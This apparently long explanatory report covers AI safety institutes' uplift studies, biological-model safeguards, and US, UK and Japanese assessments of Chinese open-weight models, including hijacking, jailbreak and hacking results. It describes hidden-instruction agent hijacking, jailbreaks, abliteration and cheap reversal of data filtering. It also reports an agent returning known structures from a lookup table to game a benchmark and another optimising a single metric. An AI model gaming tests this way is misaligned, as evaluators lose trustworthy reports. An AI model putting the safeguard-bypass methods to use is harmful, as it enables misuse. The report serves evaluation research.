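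The remedy is a larger sample. If the true rates are 20% and 35%, a study with 60 people per group has only about a 45% chance of finding a statistically significant difference at the usual 5% level. For an 80% chance, it needs about 138 people per group, or 276 in total. Kelly and colleagues recommend a stricter level of 0.5% for new causal claims, which would raise the total to about 470. Measuring the uplift to within 5 percentage points would take roughly 600 people per group.

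Few studies are that large. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a RAND interview study, covers 16 uplift studies in biology and other fields. They ranged from fewer than 20 participants to almost 5,000, with a median of 110, slightly fewer than in the example. Only three had more than 1,000.

The difference in percentage points can also obscure a large relative increase when success is rare. If AI raises a success rate from 1% to 4%, the uplift is only 3 points, but four times as many people succeed. The ratio may be more relevant than the difference when success could cause many deaths, so it seems best to report the success rates with and without AI.

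### What practitioners find difficult

A large sample reduces only random error. In interviews in July and August 2025, Paskov and colleagues asked 16 people who had run uplift studies what else goes wrong. Fourteen worked for institutions in the United States and only one for an AI company, so the interviews probably miss much of what the companies have learned from their own trials.

A problem specific to AI is that developers can change a model during a study without announcing it, whereas a drug stays the same throughout a trial. One interviewee described a publicly available model that began refusing far more requests while the researchers were still preparing their experiment. If some participants use the old version and others the new one, the study no longer tests a single treatment. If everyone gets the update at once, the comparison between groups may remain fair, but the result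 won't apply to any single version of the model. The proposed remedy is for developers to guarantee researchers a fixed version for the length of a study. Like much of the institutes' work, this depends on the companies' cooperation.

Participants also differ in how well they use AI. An interviewee from an AI company expected complete beginners to show little uplift because they don't know how to use the tool, but thought the same people might succeed after six months of practice. Researchers can measure this skill beforehand, balance it between the groups or train everyone first. The right choice depends on what a government wants to learn, since trained participants better represent the users of the near future and untrained ones better represent today's.

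It is hard to stop a control group from using AI, because anyone in an internet-only group can open a chatbot, whereas someone in a drug trial can't easily obtain the drug. Suppose that in the example a quarter of the control group secretly uses AI and succeeds at the same 35% rate as the AI group. The control group's success rate rises from 20% to almost 24%, and the measured uplift falls from 15 points to about 11. Interviewees suggested monitoring the control group, giving it restricted laptops, and offering an amnesty at the end, so that people can admit to cheating without a penalty and the researchers can exclude their data. Excluding that data could bias the results, since the people who cheat may differ from those who don't.

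There is also disagreement about which tools the control group should be allowed to use. Search engines now contain AI, and ordinary software increasingly does too. A study that forbids all AI measures its effect against a way of working that is becoming less common, while one that allows older AI tools measures only what the newest model adds. Both designs are valid, but if each new model is compared only with the last one, small uplifts could add up to a large one that no single study reports. One interviewee called this a "boiling frog" problem.

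Perhaps the most serious difficulty is that results may not transfer to the real world. Researchers cannot recruit terrorists, so they use students or professionals, who have different motives and much less time to spend. They also have to pick one route to a harmful outcome, and an interviewee pointed out that finding no uplift on one route does not rule it out on the rest. If several organisations built shared libraries of tasks, researchers could cover more routes for the same money. Another proposal is to use staggered product launches as natural experiments, since some people get a new model before others. This could work well for studying office productivity, but it is hard to see how it would work for weapons, where nobody can observe the outcome.

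Many of these problems, including cheating in the control group, unskilled users, new refusals and missing routes, tend to make AI look less helpful than it could be to a determined person. Others raise the measured uplift, because participants who expect AI to help may try harder and an artificially easy task may make success look more achievable than it is. On balance, a small measured uplift seems to be weaker evidence of safety than a large one is of danger.

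#### Attempts at common rules

In the United States, CAISSI asked for comments on 24 November 2026 on the first public draft of new guidance, NIST SP 2400-801, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Comments are open until 22 February 2027, so the draft could still change considerably. An official definition could reduce the confusion over the word "uplift" if developers and other governments adopt it.

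Kelly and colleagues have proposed 33 guidelines, drawing on standards in medicine, economics, psychology and software engineering. They also want the strength of a study's claims to depend on how far others can check it. At the lowest level, researchers disclose what they did. At the next level they share data and materials, then at the level above that an independent party verifies them, and at the highest level others repeat the analysis or experiment.

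This scale is sensible for most subjects but awkward for biology, where the materials themselves may be dangerous. Independent verification under a confidentiality agreement would be one way around this, and a government institute with security clearance seems well placed to do it.

### What is public about biology and chemistry

Of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed, six were about biology, more than any other subject. Nine of the 16 had been published, four were under review, and the researchers did not expect to publish the other three because of commercial or security concerns.

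Developers report some uplift results in model cards, the documents that accompany a new model. One interviewee complained that these often leave basic facts unclear, such as whether participants had a day or a week, and whether they took a multiple-choice exam or wrote a detailed plan. Paskov and colleagues cite Anthropic as an example of a developer that has withheld methodological details for safety reasons. Readers with only the headline figure can't calculate an interval like the one above or judge whether the task resembled the real danger.

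UK AISI appears to withhold most of its work in this field, judging by its public list of posts. In May 2024 it reported testing models for chemical and biological capabilities, but it has labelled only two posts "Chem-Bio", both from 26 October 2026. Some posts have no label, so there may be a few more. According to AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026), the Chem-Bio team shares its findings directly with leading AI companies, British officials and allied governments.

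Each of the two October studies tests a way to prevent dangerous uses of a biological AI tool while keeping the tool available for research. Neither study has human participants, so they are not uplift studies. Biological AI tools are specialised models that predict or design things such as proteins and drug molecules. They are much smaller than chatbots, and their developers usually release them as open-weight models.

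### Filtering the training data of protein models

One safeguard is to remove dangerous material from the training data, so that the model never learns it. The developers of Evo 2, a model of genomes, and ESM3-open, a protein model, removed data about certain viruses before training. According to AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), developers have sometimes cited filtering to justify releasing a model's weights openly. It is therefore important to know how hard filtering is to undo.

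*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026), by a team from UK AISI, the University of Oxford, SecureBio and elsewhere, tested the effects of removing viral proteins from training data. A protein language model learns from the amino acid sequences that make up proteins by guessing parts that researchers have hidden, much as a chatbot learns from text. The team trained models from scratch in five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, using the design of ESM-2, a popular family of protein language models. Some models saw all the data, while others saw data filtered with varying strictness. The narrowest filter removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans. The broadest removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, which together made up less than 5% of the data.

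The filters mainly affected what the models learned about viruses. In one test, the models predicted which mutations would impair a protein, and their ranking was correlated with laboratory measurements (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none). On viral proteins, moving from the smallest model to the largest raised the correlation by 0.196 without a filter but by only 0.071 with one that removed all viral proteins. On other proteins, the gains were 0.232 without the filter and 0.231 with it, so it had almost no effect there. Filtering had a bigger effect on larger models because, without it, larger models learned more about viruses.

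The effect varied a lot around this average. For the largest model, only one family of viruses showed a clear loss on the mutation test, and the same family accounted for about three quarters of the loss in the basic guessing test. The team trained each model only once, so some of the differences between sizes could be due to chance. It also trained them for less time than the original ESM-2 models, and the effect of filtering was still growing when training stopped, so a longer run would probably have shown a stronger effect.

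The safeguard was cheap to remove. Training the filtered models further on the missing data restored almost all of their lost performance. In the most expensive case, this took 12 to 20 hours on one H100, a widely used AI chip, and cost $47 to $79. The cost rose with model size, so filtering might be a more serious obstacle in much larger models, but biological models are attractive partly because they are small.

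Research on chatbots had made filtering look more promising. Filtering takes far more computing to undo than trained refusals do, and *Deep Ignorance* (2025) concluded that it was a promising layer of defence for open-weight language models. The study also found that a filtered model could still use dangerous information supplied in the conversation. Despite the extra computing required, Maiwald and colleagues estimate that reversing the filter would cost less than $100 even in the 6.9-billion-parameter model from that study.

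These results do not show that someone with $80 can make a weapon. The tests measure skill at predicting the properties of viral proteins, and no benchmark yet connects that skill to the ability to do harm. The same skill is useful for designing vaccines, so a perfect filter would also hinder medicine. The team nevertheless withheld its models, its filtered data and the code for the additional training.

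The $80 covers only the chip. A person would also need to know how to train a model, and AISI's other October study provides evidence on whether a coding agent could supply that knowledge.

### Rebuilding published tools with coding agents

Some developers publish a paper about a biological tool but keep its code and weights private, giving access only to approved applicants. *ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur et al., 2026), a joint study by UK AISI and SecureBio, tested whether AI agents could get around this restriction by rebuilding a tool from its description.

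Each agent worked in an isolated environment without internet access. It had the training data, 12 hours, one GPU and either the paper's abstract or the whole paper. Four agents attempted each of three tools three times with the abstract and three times with the whole paper, for a total of 72 attempts. The researchers also tried Claude Fable 5, but it refused the task.

ProteinMPNN, the oldest of the public tools, finds a sequence of amino acids that fits a given protein shape. RFdiffusion3 generates new protein shapes, and the study tested only its simplest function. The third tool is a closed-source molecule designer that the researchers left unnamed for commercial reasons. They scored each rebuilt tool as a percentage of the original's score on one measure. The table gives the average of three attempts with the full paper.

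| Agent | Closed-source molecule tool | ProteinMPNN | RFdiffusion3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 100.7% | 109.5% | 22.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.5% | 90.5% | 99.6% (copied known structures) |
| Kimi K3 | 99.2% | 92.0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T | 99.9% | 76.7% | 18.2% |

Every agent scored close to the maximum on the molecule tool, but the score measured only the share of outputs that were chemically valid molecules, and a valid molecule need not do anything useful or harmful. The ProteinMPNN results are better evidence because the scores vary and the best agent beat the original. Even so, Muthupandiyan and colleagues think that Claude Opus 5 optimised for this one measure rather than building a better tool overall.

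No agent clearly succeeded at rebuilding RFdiffusion3. GPT-5.6 Sol got a near-perfect score by returning known protein structures from a lookup table instead of designing new ones. Claude Opus 5's two best attempts scored about 60%, but almost all their designs lacked a structural element that is common in natural proteins. The time limit may explain part of the failure, since the original developers' training code scored zero after 12 hours on the same chip. The result therefore doesn't rule out that these agents could rebuild the tool with more time or computing power.

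Withholding the full paper made little difference. For ProteinMPNN, the average score was 84.5% with the abstract and 92.2% with the paper. The agents may already have known the tool from their training. An automated check found clear or possible signs of this in 17 of the 24 ProteinMPNN attempts, but in only three of the 24 for the closed-source tool. Results for a well-known public tool may therefore overstate how well an agent would do with an unfamiliar one. The closed-source tool is too easy a test to show whether they do.

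An attempt cost about $13 to $31 on average, including the chip. For comparison, dozens of academics worked on OpenFold, an earlier project to rebuild the protein-structure model AlphaFold2. The comparison overstates the agents' advantage, because AlphaFold2 is a much larger undertaking than ProteinMPNN, but the cost of expertise seems to have fallen a lot for simpler tools. An uplift study would be needed to find out whether a novice could direct such an agent and then use the tool.

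The agents also had a large advantage over an outsider because the researchers gave them the training data. The filtering study likewise found that a model needs data on a particular family of viruses to predict that family's proteins well, and that data on other families is not enough. Both teams conclude that controlling access to data deserves more attention as a safeguard. Such controls would have to focus on unpublished data, because most of what the protein models needed is already public.

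## American assessments of Chinese open-weight models

Between September 2025 and September 2026, CAISI published assessments of models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai. All the models were open-weight at release or became so within weeks. CAISI mainly wanted to know how far the models lagged behind American ones and how safe they were to use. The lag also matters to people who defend computer networks, because once a closed model shows a dangerous new skill, it is roughly the time they have before anyone can download a model with the same skill.

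### DeepSeek in 2025

In his AI plan of July 2025, President Trump told CAISI to evaluate frontier models from China. CAISI published its first results on 30 September 2025. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, CAISI tested three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) and four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 public and private benchmarks.

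The best American model beat DeepSeek's best model, V3.1, on almost every benchmark. The gap was largest in software engineering and hacking, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks. One American model performed about as well as V3.1 across 13 benchmarks and cost 35% less on average.

CAISI also tested the models' resistance to agent hijacking and jailbreaking. In agent hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in something an agent will read, such as an email, to try to make the agent obey them instead of its user. Agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents built on American frontier models. In the simulation, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get past a model's refusals. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94% of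 overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

The political test measured how often models repeated inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives. DeepSeek's models did so four times as often as the American ones, but NIST's announcement does not give the underlying rates, and 4% against 1% would be a much smaller problem than 80% against 20%. Downloads of DeepSeek models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January 2025, but NIST listed adoption among the areas in which DeepSeek lagged, presumably because American models still had far more users.

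In November 2025 CAISI evaluated Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and found it was the most capable Chinese model at its release, though behind the leading American models.

### How scores become months

CAISI published the next assessment, of DeepSeek V4 Pro, on 1 May 2026 and concluded that the model was about eight months behind the American frontier. It tested V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five fields (hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics) and compared it with GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini and Opus 4.6.

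To combine the benchmarks, CAISI borrows item response theory from educational testing, where examiners use it to estimate the ability of students and the difficulty of questions at the same time. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ. The probability that the model solves the task is

pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

A model has a 50% chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals the model's ability. CAISI estimates the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, then converts the abilities to a scale on which every 400 extra points multiply a model's odds of solving any task by ten.

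V4 Pro scored 800 points and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point gap means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task are about 14 times V4 Pro's (10 to the power of 460/400). If GPT-5.5 solves a task 90% of the time, its odds are 9 to 1 and V4 Pro's are about 0.64 to 1, a success rate of 39%.

To convert a gap in points into months, CAISI fits a straight line through the scores of American models that set a record when they were released, then finds when that line passed the Chinese model's score. A simplified version of this calculation uses only two American models. CAISI found that V4 Pro performed similarly to GPT-5, released in August 2025, so we assume here that GPT-5 also scored 800. GPT-5.5 reached 1,260 in April 2026.

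- Speed of the frontier: (1,260 − 800) / 8 months = 57.5 points a month
- Lag of a model that scores 800 in April 2026: (1,260 − 800) / 57.5 = 8 months
- Lag of a model that scores 999 in April 2026: (1,260 − 999) / 57.5 = 4.5 months

The last line shows how much the estimate depends on the method. Its score of 999 is that of Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. A Chinese model with that score would be two months behind if compared with the most similar American model, but four and a half months behind if compared with the simplified line, because Opus 4.6 was itself below that line.

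The lag also depends on how fast the frontier moves. If American models had improved twice as fast, the same 460-point gap would have been a lag of only four months. A shrinking lag can therefore mean either that Chinese models are catching up or that American models have recently made a large jump that nobody has had time to copy.

### Why the benchmark matters

DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. CAISI estimated that the model was eight months behind the frontier. The difference came mostly from tests that DeepSeek had not reported, including PortBench, a private CAISI benchmark in which a model rewrites a program in another language. A developer can't train on a private test, even by accident, which is a good reason to give it more weight, but outsiders can't check it.

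CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) shows the same effect within one set of results. Z.ai released the model on 16 June 2026, and CAISI completed its assessment on 8 July. These are some of the scores, in per cent:

| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (building attacks) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive (hacking puzzles) | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
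| PortBench (rewriting programs) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| SMT 2025 (school mathematics contest) | 97.8 | 95.7 | 98.7 | 95.0 |

On ExploitBench, Mythos Preview scored more than two and a half times as high as GLM-5.2. The scores in the last two rows are close because those tests have become too easy to separate the models.

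CAISI judged GLM-5.2 similar overall to GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and similar in hacking to Opus 4.6, from February 2026. That puts it about six months behind overall and four months behind in hacking. A single ability score assumes that a task hard for one model is hard for all of them. If a model is excellent at mathematics but mediocre at hacking, the combined score describes neither skill well.

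GLM-5.2 was more secure than DeepSeek's 2025 models. None of 31 publicly available hijacking attacks worked on it. When an automated system tailored attacks to it, it resisted them for longer than other open-weight models did, but not for as long as the closed American models. It refused most openly malicious requests about hacking, with or without a jailbreak, but it never refused when CAISI had it build attacks as an agent on ten ExploitBench tasks. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did. CAISI did not report on cost, adoption or political content this time.

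### The gap in hacking skills

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains how the institute estimated that these models trail the frontier by four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Staff gave each model 70 short hacking tasks and looked for a closed model with a similar success rate. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On The Last Ones, a simulated company network, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

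CAISI had also matched GLM-5.2's hacking ability to that of Opus 4.6, using mostly different tasks, so evidence from two governments supports the four-month figure. The upper end of the range is less certain. AISI treats the result from its networks as weaker evidence because it has few of them. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which was five months behind on the short tasks, did worse on The Last Ones than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not at the frontier even when it was released. The "4 to 7 months" range therefore looks too low for V4 Pro on long attacks.

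#### Kimi K3

In July 2026 the two institutes jointly assessed Moonshot's Kimi K3. Moonshot released the model on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI (2026) published a preliminary assessment on 23 July, while the weights were still private. The institutes tested only the model's hacking ability, and only selectively, because of how Moonshot hosted the model.

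ExploitBench, one of the tests they used, comes from Carnegie Mellon University. It gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, and measures how powerful an attack the model can build from each. Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. CAISI had reported 21.4% for GLM-5.2 two weeks earlier, so differences of two or three points between reports mean little. Kimi K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution, the most serious outcome, in which an attacker can run any program on the target. The most capable models achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

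On The Last Ones, a simulated network attack with 32 steps, Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps and finished the attack once in ten attempts. The best American models averaged 28.5 steps. AISI found that Opus 4.6 averaged 16, which would put Kimi K3 about five months behind on this network, or slightly less given that it finished once. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any part of the attack. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Moonshot later published the weights under a custom licence.

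#### GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but withheld the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). On 17 September, CAISI published an assessment of the model's hacking skills and called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

Japan's AI Safety Institute tested the same model with ExploitBench and published the results on 30 October. Its experience, described in 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), shows how much elicitation matters. In the first run, GLM-5.3 averaged 0.61 points out of 16, well below the 2.80 of its predecessor, GLM-5.2. The logs showed that it had submitted nothing to the grading tool on 32 of the 41 tasks. The staff then changed three settings that controlled how the test software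 handled the model's reasoning and ran both models again. This time GLM-5.3 scored 8.34 and GLM-5.2 3.37.

The corrected score for GLM-5.3 is 52% of the maximum, close to the 57% that CAISI measured for Mythos Preview. CAISI's score for GLM-5.3 was higher, about 9.8 points or 61%, but CAISI counted the best of three attempts at each task, while the Japanese institute made one. On this measure, GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, roughly matched Mythos Preview about four months after Anthropic announced it.

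The gap is wider on other measures. In the Japanese test, GLM-5.3 achieved arbitrary code execution on seven flaws, about a third as many as the leading American models did in July. Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the best result it had seen from an open model but still behind the leaders, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). In ordinary programming, the gap looks small again. KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* reports that GLM-5.3 ranked second to Claude Fable 5 on FrontierSWE, a test of difficult software projects.

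### Do the comparisons serve American policy?

Readers have good reason to be suspicious of these assessments. CAISI's mandate is both to compare American systems with those of "adversaries" and to promote American industry. When the first results came out, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said they showed that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI could produce the results he wants without falsifying anything, by choosing comparisons that favor American models.

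Some of CAISI's choices favour the American models. When it measured GLM-5.2's capabilities, it ran the American models with their outer safeguards switched off to find the most they could do. When it measured safeguards, it aimed to copy normal use, so it switched them back on and ran the Chinese models without any added protection. Each choice is reasonable by itself, but the public cannot use an American model that has both the capability scores and the safeguard scores in the report.

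The safeguards comparison in the GLM-5.2 assessment also confounds country with openness, because all the American models in it were closed and all the Chinese ones were open-weight. A gap between them could reflect the country or the difference between a service with filters and a model that people run themselves. Including an American open-weight model, such as gpt-oss, which CAISI had in its 2025 evaluation, would have helped to separate the two.

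The political test is the easiest to criticise. It checked only for one government's narratives, so it could not have detected an American model repeating misleading claims from the US government. The finding may well be true, and it is useful to a company considering DeepSeek for a news product, but the test does not measure political bias in general.

V4 Pro's relative cost depends on the American model used for comparison. CAISI excluded American models that performed much worse on public benchmarks or cost much more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, and its cost ranged from 53% less to 41% more. AISI compared V4 Pro with Opus 4.5, which performed equally well on short hacking tasks, and found that V4 Pro cost $0.28 per solved task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. CAISI's comparison is the right one for a buyer who wants the cheapest adequate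 model, while AISI's is more relevant to what an attacker saves by switching from a leading American model.

The published methods answer much of the objection on capability. CAISI says it finalized its benchmarks for the V4 Pro evaluation before it saw the results. It ran the Chinese models with the settings their developers recommend, and reproduced some of the developers' own scores to check that it had set the models up properly. For GLM-5.2's mathematics tests, it used a prompt from Z.ai, without which the scores would have been 5 to 10% lower. It has also published results that do not suit a campaign against Chinese AI, such as V4 Pro's low cost and GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking.

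Outside checks support CAISI's hacking scores in particular. The Japanese institute's corrected score for GLM-5.2 is 21.0% of the maximum, almost the same as CAISI's 21.4%. Z.ai, which had little reason to help CAISI make its case, reported about 8.7 points for GLM-5.3, between the Japanese result and CAISI's. Britain and Japan are American allies, but both used their own staff, and Britain used mostly its own tests.

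None of these checks covers hijacking, political content or the private PortBench. It seems reasonable to trust CAISI's hacking scores and to treat "eight months" as one defensible estimate among several. The ratios from 2025 seem to need more care, especially when a minister quotes them.

### What open weights change

The safeguards CAISI measured in GLM-5.2 are a minimum obstacle for someone who only types prompts. People who have the weights can stop the model from refusing by editing it, a technique called abliteration, or by training it further. CAISI did not test models altered in these ways, and notes that it measured only how easy misuse is through prompting.

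The developer of a closed model can also watch for suspicious use, filter requests, ban customers, repair a safeguard that fails, or withdraw the model altogether. AISI notes that a developer permanently loses these options once it publishes the weights, because people can copy the files and run them on unmonitored private machines. If an assessor finds a serious problem a month after release, the developer can fix the next version, but the old one stays in circulation.

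Z.ai used its two-week delay to test GLM-5.3 with selected security partners, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. This gave the partners a short head start but could not protect the model afterwards. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report that simple techniques bypassed its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests, and never worked against protected Claude models. They work for Anthropic, which sells Claude, so an independent comparison would be better. The weakness in GLM-5.3 is consistent with CAISI's finding that GLM-5.2 never refused to build attacks when acting as an agent.

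The Japanese institute mentions reports that this kind of misuse has already happened, with attackers installing an open-weight model in a cloud system they had broken into and using it from there. Cost is not much of an obstacle either, as the institute estimated the usage fees for GLM-5.3 at about $17 per ExploitBench task.

Defenders can download the same models, and it sometimes helps that nobody can withdraw or change them. A hospital can run one without sending patient data to a supplier. Researchers can study the weights directly and run an uplift study without the model changing halfway through.

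## Statistics, computing budgets and cheating: whether test results can be trusted

Test scores are the basis for both CAISI's estimate that DeepSeek V4 Pro was eight months behind the American frontier and AISI's completion rates for simulated attacks. A score can mislead by chance, or because the testers gave the model too little computing power, an automatic grader made mistakes, or the model cheated. The institutes have published work on all four problems, but they understand chance much better than cheating.

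### How much a thousand runs are worth

A language model can solve a task on one run and fail it on the next, so testers usually run each task several times. These runs are not independent, because results on the same task tend to agree. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock et al., 2025), a UK AISI paper that introduced a statistical framework of the same name, tested four models on GAIA, a set of 165 tasks for AI agents. On most tasks, the models either passed every time or failed every time.

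Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks 10 times each and succeeds in 60% of the 1,000 runs. The correlation between runs of the same task is 0.5. (At 0, runs of the same task would be no more alike than runs of different tasks, and at 1 they would all end the same way.)

- Runs needed to match one independent trial: 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.5 = 5.5
- Equivalent number of independent trials: 1,000 / 5.5 = 182
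- Standard error: √(0.6 × 0.4 / 182) = 3.6 percentage points
- Standard error if all runs were independent: √(0.6 × 0.4 / 1,000) = 1.5 points

The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from 53% to 67%, not from 57% to 63%. If a rival scored 65% on another 100 tasks of the same kind, the wrong calculation would make it look significantly better, even though the difference could be due to chance.

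More runs of the same tasks would add little information. Twenty runs per task would be equivalent to 190 independent trials, and the total could not exceed 200 however many times the same tasks were run. Spreading the original 1,000 runs over 200 tasks would be equivalent to 333 independent trials. Testers therefore learn more from new tasks than from repeating old ones, which is a problem for tests like Zero Energy, a single network that took AISI five months to build.

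The right standard error also depends on what the score is meant to measure. NIST AI 800-3, introduced in NIST's *New Report* from February 2026, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is how well a model does on the exact questions in a test, from generalized accuracy, which is how well it would do on all questions of that kind. In the example, the simple figure of 1.5 points is wrong for both, and the 3.6 points apply to generalized accuracy. For benchmark accuracy, only the variation between runs of the same task matters, so the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.6 × 0.4 / 1,000), or 1.1 points.

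NIST notes that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A government usually wants to know generalized accuracy, because attackers won't limit themselves to the tasks in a test.

### Hierarchical models

HiBayES starts from an ordinary regression equation for results that are either right or wrong:

Yᵢ ~ Binomial(1, pᵢ)

logit(pᵢ) = β₀ + β₁X₁ᵢ + … + βₖXₖᵢ

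- Yᵢ is the result of run i, 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.
- pᵢ is the probability that run i succeeds. "~ Binomial(1, pᵢ)" means that the result is a single trial with that probability, like one toss of a weighted coin.
- logit(pᵢ) is the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ)). It can take any value, while a probability has to stay between 0 and 1.
- X₁ᵢ to Xₖᵢ are k facts about the run, such as which model made it, how hard the task was and how much reasoning the testers allowed.
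- β₀ is the log-odds of success when every X is zero. Each of the other βs is the change in log-odds when its X rises by one.

CAISI compares Chinese and American models using a simple equation of this type, with one term for the model's ability and one for the task's difficulty.

A hierarchical version adds the structure of the test. Runs belong to tasks, tasks to topics and topics to broader fields, and the equation treats the members of each group as related. If a model passes both its runs on a task, an estimate from those runs alone would be 100%, which isn't credible from so few runs. The hierarchical estimate lies between 100% and the model's average on similar tasks, and moves towards the task's own result as more runs are added. This method, called partial pooling, is most useful for expensive agent tests, which may have fewer than 20 results each.

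Luettgau and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which answered 47% of 1,257 coding questions and 84% of 6,768 reasoning questions correctly. A plain average over all the questions is about 78%, close to the reasoning score because most of the questions were on reasoning. The hierarchical model put overall performance midway between the two scores. Averaging the two percentages would give the same result, but Luettgau and colleagues argue that it would not give a reliable measure of uncertainty.

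The method is Bayesian, so it produces a probability for every possible value of a score. This is useful when a result falls near a safety threshold. If a developer's policy treats 25% on some test as dangerous, a score of 24.9% is no more reassuring than 25.1%. The probability that the true rate exceeds 25% is a better basis for a decision than either score.

#### Objections to the method

A Bayesian analysis needs prior assumptions, which critics call subjective. Luettgau and colleagues reply that the analyst states them openly, so others can challenge them. One of their own assumptions seems worth challenging. In the Claude example, they assumed in effect that coding and reasoning scores would usually be within a few percentage points of each other, but the real gap was 37 points. The thousands of answers in the data outweighed this assumption, but with only 20 answers it would have pulled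 the two estimates close together.

Their rule for declaring two models equivalent is a bigger problem. If one model's 95% interval lies entirely inside the other's, they conclude that the models perform equally well. But two models with only five runs each would have very wide intervals, which could easily meet this condition even if the models differed greatly in ability. Someone could use the rule to argue from almost no data that a new model is no more dangerous than the last one. An interval for the difference between the models would show how uncertain the comparison is.

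The core of the method has held up better. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compares the hierarchical method with three alternatives, including the cluster bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling whole groups of results. On an agent benchmark, the hierarchical method's estimates of how much reasoning helps were four times less sensitive to the amount of data. The paper's models are part of the HiBayES software package, so the comparison was probably not independent.

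*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) presents a package built mainly on conventional rather than Bayesian statistics, although one of the intervals it recommends is Bayesian. The paper treats this choice as less important than reporting some uncertainty, which many evaluators still don't do.

#### What NIST found with 22 models

NIST tried a similar approach, the generalized linear mixed model, on results from 22 AI models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (science), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) and Global-MMLU Lite (knowledge in several languages). The estimates of generalized accuracy were close to ordinary averages but had narrower uncertainty intervals. The extra precision depends on more assumptions about the data, some of which evaluators can check.

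The method can also show why a model fails. Models averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, "Penguins in a Table", which has word problems about small tables, and "Formal Fallacies", which asks whether an argument is valid. On the penguin problems, models answered repeated questions more consistently, but their success varied more from one question to another. On the fallacies, they more often got a question right once and wrong the next time. A user could reduce these inconsistent errors by asking several times and taking the most common answer, but that would do little for a question the model always gets wrong.

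NIST also found that the difficulty labels question writers assigned in GPQA-Diamond were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models. AISI grades its cyber tasks by the human expertise they require, so a model's result at "expert" level may be weaker evidence of its skill than a reader would assume from the label.

### Computing budgets

Even a precise score can be too low if the testers stopped the model too soon. Most tests limit the number of tokens a model may use per attempt. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* explains that these limits rarely mattered until late 2025, because models lost track of the task and made no use of extra tokens. AISI and Irregular found in a March 2026 study that newer models could make good use of 10 to 50 times the usual limit.

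About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the token limit rose from 10 million to 50 million. Each doubling of the limit added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate, so steady gains require exponentially more computing. Even so, a run with the 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. At the average price, five runs on each of 95 tasks would cost about $4,750, which is not much for a government deciding whether a model is dangerous.

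#### Seven benchmarks

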